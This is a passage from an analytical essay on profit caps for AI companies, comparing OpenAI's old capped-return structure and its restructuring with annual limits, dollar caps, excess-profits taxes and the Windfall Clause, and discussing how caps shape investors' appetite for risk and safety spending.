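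Critics reply that the old claim was mainly a bet on an extreme outcome, and that an immediate sale leaves out most of its value. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine (not the venture capitalist quoted earlier) that the old caps totalled about $272 billion, close to the $275 billion later revealed in court. Mowshowitz also quotes a calculation, based on the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth, that values OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. At that value, Microsoft's share would have been under 1%, and nearly all the rest would have gone to the nonprofit. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Mowshowitz's conclusion that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

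The rise in OpenAI's price since then favours the critics. In a sale at $1.25 trillion, holders of the 2023 claims would take $387 billion after two increases. Later investors have put in about $180 billion. The nonprofit would receive about $680 billion if those investors got their money back once, or about $500 billion if they got it back twice over. Its stock, now about 22% of the company, is worth $276 billion at the same price.

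That comparison makes the old terms look better than they would have been, because it uses $1.25 trillion, the price of a company without caps. Investors would have paid less for capped claims, and OpenAI might not have raised all of the $180 billion.

The 20% increases make an even larger difference over time. The next table shows what the nonprofit would receive if OpenAI made no payments before the end of 2039, when the warrant is close to expiring. By then, fifteen increases would have raised the 2023 claims from $275 billion to $4.2 trillion. The table leaves out the claims of investors who came after 2023, which would reduce the payouts in the first two columns, and any further dilution, which would reduce those in the third.

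| Value of OpenAI | Old terms, caps fixed | Old terms, caps rising 20% a year | New terms, 22% of the stock, before the warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25 trillion | $1.0 trillion | little or nothing | $0.3 trillion |
| $3 trillion | $2.7 trillion | little or nothing | $0.7 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $0.9 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $5.9 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
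| $30.9 trillion | $30.6 trillion | $26.8 trillion | $6.8 trillion |

With fixed caps, the old claim is better in every row. With caps that rise each year, the new stock is better until OpenAI is worth about $5.3 trillion. OpenAI could have limited the increases by paying investors early, since a holder's cap stopped rising once they had received the full amount, but that would have taken hundreds of billions of dollars in cash.

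The warrant starts to pay at about $5.9 trillion, close to the point where the old claim becomes worth more than the new stock. It therefore replaces some of what the nonprofit lost in the outcomes where it lost most, but it can't replace much. At $10 trillion, a warrant on a tenth of the October 2025 shares would pay about $350 billion, against a shortfall of $3.7 trillion. To close the gap, it would have to cover about as many shares as the whole company had in October 2025.

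The dispute depends on how likely OpenAI is to be worth more than about $5 trillion, and on whether the 20% increases would have stayed in force. If such a value is unlikely, the Foundation exchanged a claim whose value the increases were eroding for shares it can eventually sell, and OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. If the $30.9 trillion outcome has even a 10% chance, the exchange cost the Foundation about $2 trillion in expected value from that outcome alone, before counting the warrant and without discounting for the wait.

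The Foundation's present resources are also smaller than the headline figure of $130 billion suggests. Much of that sum exists only on paper, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, which reports a recent round of grants worth $40.5 million, or 0.03% of the total. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of nonprofits that monitors OpenAI, asked whether the Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". His concern is about who controls the money, and a larger stake would not resolve it.

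## How do other kinds of cap compare with a fixed multiple?

A fixed multiple takes the most from early investors and usually nothing from late ones. A limit on annual return takes the most from investors in companies that succeed quickly. A limit tied to the size of the world economy takes almost nothing from anyone until a single company earns more than three times the largest profit on record.

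The table applies these limits to two investors after ten years. The early investor, from the first example, put in $10 million at a $100 million valuation and has since been diluted to 5% of the company. The late investor put in $10 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation and has not been diluted. The last column uses the Windfall Clause, a proposed commitment by AI developers to give away part of any profit that is very large relative to world output.

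| Investor | Company value | Stake without a cap | Kept under a 100x cap | Kept under a limit of 20% a year | Kept under the Windfall Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $60 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | $62 million | $3 billion |
| Early | $5 trillion | $250 billion | $1 billion | $62 million | about $249 billion |
| Late | $5 trillion | $33 billion | $33 billion | $33 billion | $33 billion |
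| Late | $60 trillion | $400 billion | $400 billion | $62 billion | about $360 billion |

The Windfall Clause figures are based on the assumptions that the company is worth 32 times its after-tax profit, like US megacaps in early 2026, that it pays a quarter of its profit in tax, and that giving away a tenth of the profit lowers the value of the shares by a tenth.

The table has no separate column for dollar limits because, for a single investor, a dollar limit is equivalent to a multiple. Dollar limits are more useful in commercial contracts, where there may be no stake to multiply.

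### Annual limits

If an investor may earn at most a rate r each year, then after T years

highest multiple allowed = (1 + r)^T

A limit of 20% a year, compounded, allows a return of 6.2x after ten years and 100x after about 25. The table compares this limit with the annual return that a fixed 100x cap allows.

| Years until the investor gets paid | Highest multiple at 20% a year | Highest annual return under a 100x cap |
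|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5x | 151% |
| 10 | 6.2x | 58% |
| 15 | 15x | 36% |
| 20 | 38x | 26% |
| 25 | 95x | 20% |
| 30 | 237x | 17% |

A fixed multiple and an annual return limit differ most when an investment succeeds quickly. Anthropic's May 2023 investors had made 52 times their money on paper three years later, well below a 100x cap. A limit of 20% a year would have allowed them 1.7x.

Annual limits also bind far more often than a 100x cap. A 20% annual limit compounds to about 6.2x over ten years, and Correlation's counts imply that about 7% or 8% of financings returned more than that. If all of them took ten years, the limit would have bound on that share, compared with roughly 0.18% for a 100x cap. Under the assumptions that put a fifth of the expected return above 100x, between 45% and two thirds of it is above 6.2x.

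These figures assume that the unused allowance compounds. A contract can do this by keeping a running balance that starts at the amount invested, grows by 20% a year and falls with every payment. A $10 million stake would have a balance of $12 million after a year. If the company then paid $2 million, the balance would return to $10 million, and the company could pay $2 million every year forever without clearing it. An annual limit may therefore never end the investor's claim, whereas a fixed multiple eventually does. OpenAI's fixed multiples worked somewhat like an annual limit because they increased by 20% a year.

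Most annual limits used in practice are much stricter, because they apply to dividends and do not compound. New York's 1926 housing law gave tax relief to companies that built cheap apartments and limited their dividends to 6% a year. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $600,000 a year, or $6 million over ten years, plus the original stake.

In 2005 Britain introduced a similar limit for community interest companies, which are businesses that must serve a community purpose. From 2010 they could pay yearly dividends of at most 20% of the amount originally paid for each share. The table uses the same 20% rate, but without compounding, an investor would have 3x after ten years, including the original stake, and would need almost 500 years to reach 100x. If the company closes, shareholders get back only what they paid for their shares, and the surplus must go to a charity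 or a similar body. In 2014 the government dropped the limit per share to make these companies more attractive to investors, but kept a rule that dividends may not exceed 35% of the profits available to distribute.

Limited-dividend companies suit steady businesses such as housing, where most projects succeed. Most venture financings lose money, so returns capped at 6% on the rest could not make up the losses.

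### A total in dollars

OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft have a limit of this kind. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that the payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, regardless of its technological progress, but "subject to a total cap". The companies have not announced the amount, but Reuters (2026), citing The Information, reported that it is $38 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, puts Microsoft's share at 20% of OpenAI's product sales.

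At a 20% share of sales, Microsoft reaches the $38 billion cap once OpenAI has sold $190 billion worth of products. If the count began in 2026 and sales stayed at the $25 billion a year of early 2026, Microsoft would receive about $25 billion by the end of 2030 and never reach the cap. If sales grew steadily to the $200 billion that OpenAI has forecast for 2030, Microsoft would reach it during 2029. So, like a profit cap, this cap costs Microsoft money only if OpenAI does well.

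Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* reports an estimate that the cap will save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. That looks high. Added to the $38 billion OpenAI would still pay, it implies uncapped payments of $135 billion, which at a 20% revenue share would require $675 billion of sales. If annual sales grew steadily to $200 billion, total sales would be about $440 billion and the saving about $50 billion.

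Unlike an equity cap, this limit does not depend on the company's profit. OpenAI owes a payment on every sale, even while it is losing money, so the $38 billion is closer to a debt with uncertain timing than to a share of profit.

### The flat stretch in a participation cap

Venture investors have long used a cap of their own. They usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary (common) shareholders are paid if another company buys the startup. Holders of participating preferred shares then also take their percentage of what remains. A participation cap limits their combined total, often to two or three times the investment. Investors can always give up these rights by converting to common stock and take a plain percentage instead.

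Suppose an investor pays $10 million for 20% of a company, with participation capped at 3x, or $30 million. If a buyer pays V million dollars for the company and V is at least 10, the investor receives the larger of two amounts:

participating: 10 + 0.2 × (V − 10), but no more than 30

converting: 0.2 × V

| Sale price | Participating | Converting | Investor takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $18 million | $10 million | $18 million |
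| $110 million | $30 million | $22 million | $30 million |
| $130 million | $30 million | $26 million | $30 million |
| $150 million | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| $200 million | $30 million | $40 million | $40 million |

The investor's payoff is flat for sale prices between $110 million and $150 million, because the cap has stopped the participating claim from growing and converting is not yet worth more. The extra $40 million all goes to the common shareholders, who are mostly founders and employees. If someone offers $110 million, the investor therefore gains nothing by holding out for $150 million, while the common shareholders would receive 50% more.

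A profit cap also flattens the investor's payoff, but the payoff never rises again, which is why investors who routinely accept a 3x participation cap would refuse a 3x profit cap. The participation cap reduces their payout only in middling outcomes. In a huge success they convert to common shares, and preferred shares normally convert automatically when a company goes public. Participation caps are therefore a poor precedent for limiting extreme returns, though they show that investors and founders can handle a payoff with a flat stretch.

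### Excess-profits taxes

Governments have capped profits by law, mostly in wartime. The US excess profits tax for 1918 applied to profit above $3,000 plus 8% of the capital invested in the business. Companies paid 30% on profit between that level and 20% of invested capital, and 65% on anything above 20%. A separate test could increase the tax if profits had grown a lot since before the war. The tax raised about $2.5 billion on 1918 profits, nearly four times as much as the ordinary corporate income tax.

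During the Second World War, American companies could choose to measure excess profit against either their invested capital or their average earnings in 1936–1939. Congress set the top rate at 50% in 1940, replaced it with a flat 90% rate in 1942, and raised that to 95% for 1944, with a tenth of the tax to be refunded after the war. Ordinary and excess-profits taxes together could not exceed 80% of a company's income. The excess-profits tax raised around $11 billion in the 1945 fiscal year, about a quarter of federal receipts, and Congress abolished it from the start of 1946.

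These rates leave companies very little reason to control costs. A company that kept 5 cents of each extra dollar of profit, or 14.5 cents after the refund, gave up only that much by spending the dollar on advertising or a better office. A fixed profit cap weakens the incentive further, because capped investors keep nothing above the limit.

The choice of baseline would matter a lot for AI companies. A company that lost money in the base years would have no normal earnings to compare with, so almost all its later profit would count as excess. Using invested capital as the baseline favors a company that has raised a lot of money, but the allowance then depends on how much investors paid in, regardless of how risky the investment was.

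Investors can't negotiate a tax in advance, and a tax imposed after they invest takes money they had counted on. The price they pay already reflects a contractual cap. But a tax applies to every company, so no developer can avoid it by declining to sign a contract.

### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI developers bind themselves, before anyone has made extreme profits, to donate part of any they later make. They define a windfall roughly as an annual pre-tax profit of at least 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A "windfall function" sets the amount owed and works like an income tax with brackets. They offer the following brackets as an illustration, not a firm proposal.

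| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Profit at 2026 world output | Share of profit within the bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | up to $126 billion | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% |
| 1–10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% |
| 10–100% | above $12.6 trillion | 50% |

The dollar figures use the forecast of world output in 2026 from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), which is $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates. Adjusting for the lower prices in poorer countries gives $222.8 trillion, which would raise every threshold by about three quarters, so a real clause would have to specify the measure.

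A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on the rest. The total would be 0.209% of world output, or about a tenth of its profits. At 2026 output, it would earn $2.5 trillion and give away $264 billion.

O'Keefe and colleagues scale the thresholds to the world economy because a profit that looks like a windfall today might be modest in a much larger economy. The clause is meant for a future in which AI may speed up growth, so a fixed dollar threshold could be badly wrong by the time it applied. In their example, a company with a profit of $5 trillion (in 2010 dollars) in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion. If the thresholds were instead fixed at 1% and 10% of the 2026 world economy, a company could move into a higher bracket simply because the world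 had become richer.

The other features are meant to encourage companies to sign and then to keep earning. The 1% bracket is close to what large American companies already give to charity, and small early payments would test the system and make it harder for a company to argue later that it never meant to be bound. A company pays a large share only once it is far ahead of its competitors. The marginal rates jump at each threshold, but the total owed rises smoothly, so a company always keeps more if it earns more.

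Unlike a fixed multiple, the Windfall Clause treats early and late shareholders equally, because the company pays and each share loses the same amount. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider a variant that, like OpenAI's cap, limits the dividends on each share, but they note that it could leave some shareholders without further dividends. Other variants base the payment on the company's stock-market value, which is harder to understate than profit, or give a nonprofit new shares once profits pass a threshold.

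Signing a windfall clause is cheap only while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion from 2060 onwards, and would then owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounting at 10% a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They multiply by 0.9 for each year of waiting, whereas the usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion. The comparison still makes the clause look too expensive, because it sets the cost of a permanent commitment against one year of donations.

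A company that already expects enormous profits would face a much larger cost, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this makes the project urgent. In an earlier, shorter version, also titled *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) concede that taxing windfalls might be better overall. They prefer the clause as a first step because it requires persuading a few companies instead of a political majority and could send money abroad, which national taxes seldom do.

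### When would the clause start?

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm whose profits exceeded 0.1% of world output. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, was at about 0.06%. Aramco's best year since then was 2022, when it earned $161 billion after tax and roughly $300 billion before tax. The clause applies to pre-tax profits, which were about 0.3% of world output that year, probably the highest share any company has reached in recent decades. Under the clause, Aramco would have owed about $2 billion.

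An AI company, the chipmaker NVIDIA, has since crossed the lowest threshold. It made an operating profit of $77.5 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026, after $53.5 billion and $63.7 billion in the previous two quarters, for a nine-month total of $195 billion. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about $272 billion, or 0.22% of world output. NVIDIA has not signed the clause, but under its terms the company would owe about $1.5 billion, or half a percent of its profit.

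The 20% rate starts at $1.26 trillion of profit, more than four times NVIDIA's figure. Under the price and tax assumptions above, a company earning that much would be worth around $30 trillion, about the same as the AGI valuation that critics of OpenAI's restructuring have cited.

Today's AI valuations do not require anything like that. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson's (2026) main calculation is that OpenAI and Anthropic would need yearly after-tax cash flows of about $330 billion and $367 billion in ten years' time to justify their spring 2026 valuations. These are 0.26% and 0.29% of current world output. Before tax at 25%, they would be about $440 billion and $490 billion, or 0.35% and 0.39%. If world output keeps growing at the pace the IMF forecasts up to 2031, it will be close to $200 trillion in 2036, and the pre-tax shares will be 0.22% and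 0.25%.

Both companies could therefore justify those prices while giving away less than 1% of their profits. Even if their profits doubled, both would stay below the threshold of 1% of world output. On a profit of $440 billion and invested capital of $200 billion (roughly what OpenAI has raised so far), the 1918 tax would have taken about $270 billion, while the clause would take about $3 billion at current world output.

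*Predistribution over Redistribution*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, mainly objects that the clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. The numbers support this, and also show that the clause raises much less when profits are split among several companies. Suppose five AI developers each earned 0.9% of world output. Their combined profit would be about $5.7 trillion a year, and together they would give away about $50 billion. One company earning the same total would give away about $900 billion. Lower thresholds, or thresholds that apply to the industry's combined profit, would fix this, but companies would then have to agree to payments that depend on their competitors' profits as well as their own.

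Lower thresholds would also affect more investment decisions. A project that returns 20% a year before tax returns 15% after a 25% tax. If the company also gives away 20% of its pre-tax profit, the return drops to 11%. At the 50% rate it drops to 5%, less than most investors would accept. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a company whose profit exceeds 1% of world output could still invest enormous sums. It could, but the clause would reduce its incentive to do so, and lower thresholds would reduce that incentive sooner.

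## Does a cap make investors want more risk or less?

A cap's effect on risk-taking depends on how close the company is to the cap. An investor far below the cap wants much the same risks as an ordinary shareholder. Near the cap, the investor becomes cautious, because gains beyond it would go to someone else while the investor would still bear losses. Well above it, the investor has little interest in further growth and mostly wants to collect the money soon.

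One aim of OpenAI's cap was for investors and employees to develop AGI in a way that "balances commerciality with safety and sustainability" (quoted in Weiss). A cap can help with this, but only for some kinds of risk and over a limited range of company values.

### Gambling at the bottom, caution at the top

Shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose what they paid for their shares and nothing more. If a company fails while it still owes money, its lenders and landlords bear the rest of the loss. Shares in a company close to failure therefore reward gambling. A cap has the opposite effect on shares in a successful company. If the company is worth V and owes D, and C is the most that all its shareholders together may receive, then

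shareholders receive min(max(V − D, 0), C)

Suppose a company owes $100 million and its shareholders can receive at most $200 million in total. When the company is worth $100 million, it can take a gamble with a 20% chance of raising its value to $300 million and an 80% chance of cutting it to $20 million. When it is worth $400 million, it can take another gamble with equal chances of ending at $700 million or $250 million.

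| Company value now | Choice | Average company value afterwards | Shareholders' average payoff, no cap | Shareholders' average payoff, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | play safe | $100 million | nothing | nothing |
| $100 million | gamble | $76 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| $400 million | play safe | $400 million | $300 million | $200 million |
| $400 million | gamble | $475 million | $375 million | $175 million |

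The first gamble destroys $24 million of value on average, yet shareholders want it with or without the cap because the lenders bear the loss. They would still want it if the cap were lowered to $50 million, since an average of $10 million is better than nothing. The second gamble creates $75 million of value on average, but shareholders would take it only if their returns were uncapped.

AI developers have large fixed obligations, so the incentive to gamble near failure could one day matter for them. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic must meet these commitments before shareholders receive anything. But it had $131 billion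 on hand even before its IPO, so it is far from the point where its shareholders would gain from a reckless bet.

At the other extreme, an investor far above the cap thinks like a well-secured lender. If OpenAI's caps had stayed in force, its value could have fallen by more than half from its November 2026 level before Microsoft lost anything.

### Two plans

The level of the cap determines which risks an investor turns down. Suppose a company must choose between plan A, which has a 50% chance of returning 20x to investors, and plan B, which has a 5% chance of returning 300x. Both otherwise return nothing. Without a cap, A is worth 10x on average and B is worth 15x, so an investor who cares only about the average prefers B. Large diversified funds are close to this kind of investor.

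Under a 100x cap, B is worth 5% of 100x, or 5x, while A is still worth 10x. The preference flips at a cap of 200x, where both plans are worth 10x.

| Cap | Investor's average, plan A | Investor's average, plan B | Investor prefers | Residual claimant's average, plan A | Residual claimant's average, plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, or 300x and above | 10x | 15x | B | nothing | nothing |
| 250x | 10x | 12.5x | B | nothing | 2.5x |
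| 200x | 10x | 10x | either | nothing | 5x |
| 100x | 10x | 5x | A | nothing | 10x |
| 20x | 10x | 1x | A | nothing | 14x |
| 10x | 5x | 0.5x | A | 5x | 14.5x |

A cap of 300x or more changes nothing. A cap between 200x and 300x costs the investor money but doesn't change which plan the investor prefers. Below 200x, the investor prefers the plan that creates less total value.

A cap affects how much risk an investor wants only if some plan could return more than the cap, so a 100x cap gives no new incentive to someone who buys into a company at a $1.5 trillion valuation.

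Real choices are less stark than A and B, since a strategy with a better chance of 300x usually has a better chance of 50x too. In the averages given earlier for power-law winners, lowering the tail exponent from 1.5 to 1.05, which makes extreme outcomes more common, raises the average winner's return sevenfold without a cap but only 1.8-fold under a 100x cap. An uncapped investor would accept a drop in the chance of winning from 35% to 5% in exchange for the fatter tail, while a capped one would go no lower than about 19%. Under a 100x cap, a venture investor will still give up some chance of winning for a shot at an extreme outcome, but much less than without the cap.

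### Some safety measures are gambles too

Being cautious about money is different from being cautious about safety. Weiss gives the example of a startup worth $100 million that is considering a safety feature. The feature has a 50% chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million because of its cost, so on average it adds $5 million.

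An uncapped shareholder who owns half the company gains $2.5 million on average from the safety feature and supports it. If that shareholder's payout is capped at $50 million, the good outcome adds nothing and the bad one costs $5 million, so the feature loses them $2.5 million on average. At a cap of $5 million, the shareholder is indifferent, and a little concern for the public would be enough to win their support. A cap of $500 million has no effect. Only the middle cap, which is close to what the shareholder already expects to receive, gives them a reason to oppose the feature.

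Weiss's arithmetic is right, but the example covers only safety measures that widen the range of financial outcomes. Many narrow it, as insurance does. Suppose an investor's stake would be worth $2 billion without a cap, and there is an 8% chance of a disaster that wipes out the company. A safety programme would cut that chance to 2% but reduce the company's value by a tenth.

- Without a cap, the stake is worth $1.84 billion on average if the company skips the programme and $1.76 billion if it goes ahead, so the investor opposes it.
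- With a $1 billion cap, the averages are $920 million and $980 million, so the investor supports it.

This is the best case for a cap as a safety device. The capped investor doesn't mind losing the tenth, which would have gone to the residual claimant anyway, but still wants to avoid the disaster. The cap has this effect only when the company is already worth much more than the value at which the cap binds.

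### A fixed multiple rewards speed

An investor gains nothing by waiting after reaching a fixed cap. At a discount rate of 20% a year, 100x received in five years is worth 40x today, and 100x received in ten years is worth 16x. Someone certain of reaching the cap in ten years would therefore prefer a plan with more than a 40% chance of reaching it in five, even if that plan otherwise paid nothing.

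This matters for decisions to delay. Suppose a company could be sold today for 120 times what an investor put in, or could spend a year on safety testing and then be sold for 144 times. An uncapped investor who discounts future returns at 20% a year would be indifferent. An investor with a 100x cap would receive the same amount either way, so the delay would make the payout worth a sixth less.

OpenAI's 20% annual increases would have removed this pressure at the nonprofit's expense. The cap would have risen from 100x to 120x after a year, so the investor would have lost nothing by waiting. A compounding limit on annual return also removes the pressure.

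### A limit per dollar rewards more dollars

Most caps are multiples of the amount invested, so investors can raise the ceiling by putting in more money. The best-studied example comes from electricity and gas companies. Regulators set their prices so that they can recover their running costs and earn an approved return on the capital they have invested. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, analysed what such a company does when the approved return s is higher than the return r that its investors actually require. Its profit above the cost of capital is then

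surplus = (s − r) × capital invested

and the company can increase it only by investing more capital.

Suppose investors require an 8% return and the regulator allows 10%. A utility can keep its network reliable by hiring repair crews for $70 million a year or by buying $1 billion of new equipment, on which investors require $80 million a year. The crews are cheaper, but the utility only recovers their wages. The equipment earns $100 million a year, $20 million more than investors require. The utility therefore buys the equipment, and its customers pay $30 million a year more than they would have paid for the crews, before counting wear and tear.

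For decades economists regarded the evidence for this effect as weak. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, looked for it in four decades of regulators' decisions about US electricity and gas utilities. The approved returns on shareholders' money were one to five percentage points above the estimated cost of that money. When a utility's gap widened by one percentage point, its capital assets rose by 3–4%. In the version held by the London School of Economics, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis give 2–4% and describe the link more cautiously, as a correspondence.

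The comparison is within each utility over time and has no source of random variation in approved returns, so other causes may explain part of the result. The effect on customers was also modest. Excess returns cost consumers about $7 billion a year, but the great majority of that came from paying too much on existing capital rather than from unnecessary investment.

A capped AI company could create a stronger version of the same incentive. The early investor's $10 million stake would be worth $3 billion without a cap, but the investor may keep only $1 billion. If the 100x cap applied to the investor's total contribution, putting in another $20 million would raise the ceiling to $3 billion and let the investor keep $2 billion more. A company can prevent this by applying the cap separately to each purchase of shares.

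Separate caps do not solve the problem when the claims are for fixed amounts of money, as OpenAI's were. If a company is certain to pay all its claims in full, an investor who adds $1 billion under a 7x cap will get $7 billion, however small a share of the company the money would have bought. Investors would then want to contribute as much as the company would accept, at the residual claimant's expense, and an AI developer would spend most of the money on computing power.

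The comparison with utilities is limited because a regulator sets prices so that a utility is likely to earn its approved return, whereas most startups never come near a 100x cap. Investors therefore have little incentive to add dollars until a company is clearly going to reach its caps, and the company can then respond by offering new investors a lower multiple.

### A cap does not charge for harm

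A cap reduces investors' gain from success but doesn't increase their penalty for harming other people. In the two-plan example, the 100x cap steers investors to plan A whether or not it is safer for others. If plan A means releasing a product early for a fairly reliable 20x, and plan B means years of uncertain research, the cap favours the early release.

Fines and liability target the harm itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a market in which a supplier provides AI models to firms that build products on them. These firms bear costs when a model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally raises the supplier's safety spending. In this analysis, audits and fines raise it further, but they lower profits and may slow adoption. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits but need public money. The analysis assumes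 that all the firms using the supplier's models are alike.

The evidence on how strongly protection from losses affects safety is less clear than the theory. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that companies with such protection may take excessive risks or cut corners, but it describes the empirical evidence as mixed and says that nobody has directly studied safety spending in the AI market. It also notes that an unsafe release can damage a company's reputation, which gives even a purely commercial developer some reason to be careful.

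Sharing the gains can improve safety in one situation, a race between developers. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, extend a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, and the fastest firm wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. If firms know each other's abilities, then

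winner's safety = lead over the next firm ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. Enmity measures how bad a firm considers a rival's victory, on a scale where 0 is no worse than winning and 1 is as bad as disaster. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.25, so disaster has a 75% chance.

Suppose every firm has promised to give half of any prize to good causes, and the firms regard such a donation as only 20% as bad as a disaster. Losing becomes less bad because the loser also benefits from the winner's donations. Effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.44, and the winner's safety rises to 0.45. If the firms pledged at least 79% of the prize, the winner would be fully safe.

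The result depends on what the firms think of the donations. If they disliked the donations as much as a rival's victory, the same half-share pledge would raise safety only from 0.25 to 0.3. The result also requires every competitor to sign. Bova and colleagues propose that the pledge take effect only once all have signed, and find that firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. A cap at one company does not make losing to uncapped rivals any less bad.

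### Evidence from venture capital

No study has measured how a profit cap changes risk-taking at an AI company. The closest evidence concerns a change in the other direction, when the US government let investors keep more of their gains. *Tax Incentives and Venture Capital Risk-Taking* (Campello and Junqueira, 2025), a working paper in an Oxford University series, studies a tax break for investments in small companies. Before 2009, investors who held eligible shares for at least five years paid 14% tax on their gains. Congress cut the rate in 2009 and abolished the tax on new eligible investments in 2010.

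Only some industries qualified for the tax break, so Campello and Junqueira could compare eligible investments with others before and after the change, and holdings of more than five years with shorter ones. Their data cover 158,000 pairings of investors and companies. Where the tax break applied, venture capital firms were 74% more likely to back startups that were not yet selling a product and 20% less likely to share the risk with other investors. Their companies failed 71% more often, raising the yearly failure rate from about 2% to about 3.4%. Companies that reached an exit had valuations 131% higher, and the chance of becoming a unicorn doubled.

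Angel investors and corporations compared the same kinds of startup but did not change their behaviour in this way. Campello and Junqueira attribute the difference to how venture capitalists earn their money. Venture capitalists usually receive a fifth of a fund's profits, called carried interest, and bear almost none of its losses, so a larger upside makes risky companies more attractive to them.

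These are very large responses to a 14-point tax cut, and the results are preliminary. The tax also applied to every gain, while a 100x cap affects only the rarest. Still, the findings suggest that a cap low enough to limit returns fairly often would make venture capitalists more cautious but would have less effect on the corporations that supply much of the money for AI.

Because fund managers earn carried interest, which is a share of the profit, a cap reduces their earnings by a larger proportion than it reduces their investors' payout. If a $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies, and 19 return nothing while one returns 60x, the fund receives $300 million. The managers' fifth of the $200 million profit is $40 million. A 30x cap halves the fund's payout to $150 million but cuts the managers' share by three quarters, to $10 million. With a 20x cap, the fund only gets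 its $100 million back, so the managers earn no carried interest.

This matters because venture capitalists influence the companies they fund as well as choosing them. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) argues that they often push founders to take more risk, whereas legal scholarship usually holds that they sit on startup boards to keep founders disciplined. A fund can spread its risks over many companies, while a founder has most of their wealth in one, so the founder is usually more cautious. In the paper's account, investors persuade founders to gamble by offering private benefits: a chance to sell some shares early, job security when the company struggles, and a soft landing if it fails. The gambles include growing before the product is ready, selling at a loss for years, and breaking laws in the hope of changing them. Customers, employees and the public bear part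 of the risk without agreeing to it.

Broughman and Wansley support this with a model of two funding rounds, case studies, and evidence that investors have been giving up control. The share of startup boards that venture capitalists controlled after the Series A round fell from 37.3% in 2002 to 10.1% in 2017. They also cite a finding that the 25% of funds with the most company-specific risk beat their expected return by 2.55% per quarter, while the 25% with the least fell short by 1.6%. None of this proves that the bargain they describe exists. Greater competition among investors and cheaper cloud computing could also explain why boards have become more lenient, and they accept that there may be several causes. If they are right, though, capping investors' gains would remove a source of pressure on founders to take risks.

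### Do investors' preferences matter if they lack control?

Investors have had little formal say at the leading AI developers. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company while the caps were in force. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Large companies that are both investors and business partners mainly hold non-voting shares.

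Investors have other ways to get what they want, such as threatening to withhold the next round of funding. Weiss shows how this can affect even a perfectly public-spirited board. Suppose a product would do 5 units of good for society as it stands and 15 with an added safety feature. An investor threatens to close the company unless it releases the product now. The board gives in, because 5 is better than nothing, and society loses 10. If the product would instead do 5 units of harm without the feature and 5 units of good with it, the board lets the company close, and society loses 5.

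OpenAI's board faced this kind of pressure in November 2023, after it dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft said it would hire him, investors considered writing their stakes down to zero, and almost all employees threatened to leave. Five days after the dismissal, the board reinstated him, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. Investors and employees both opposed the board even though their returns were capped at the time.

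Some investors had made removing the caps a condition of funding, so the caps' later removal is further evidence of investors' influence. Investors have more leverage when a company needs their money more. Anthropic had spent only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to Mowshowitz, so the threat to withhold money is weak for now. Suppliers of computing power may have more influence, because Anthropic can't operate without them.

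A cap does little to change what investors want when they are also the lab's suppliers. A cloud provider that sells computing power to a lab earns more when the lab builds larger models, even if the return on its shares is capped. In 2023, deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups. Weiss also cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11% ranked financial returns above strategic aims.

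### What the residual claimant and employees want

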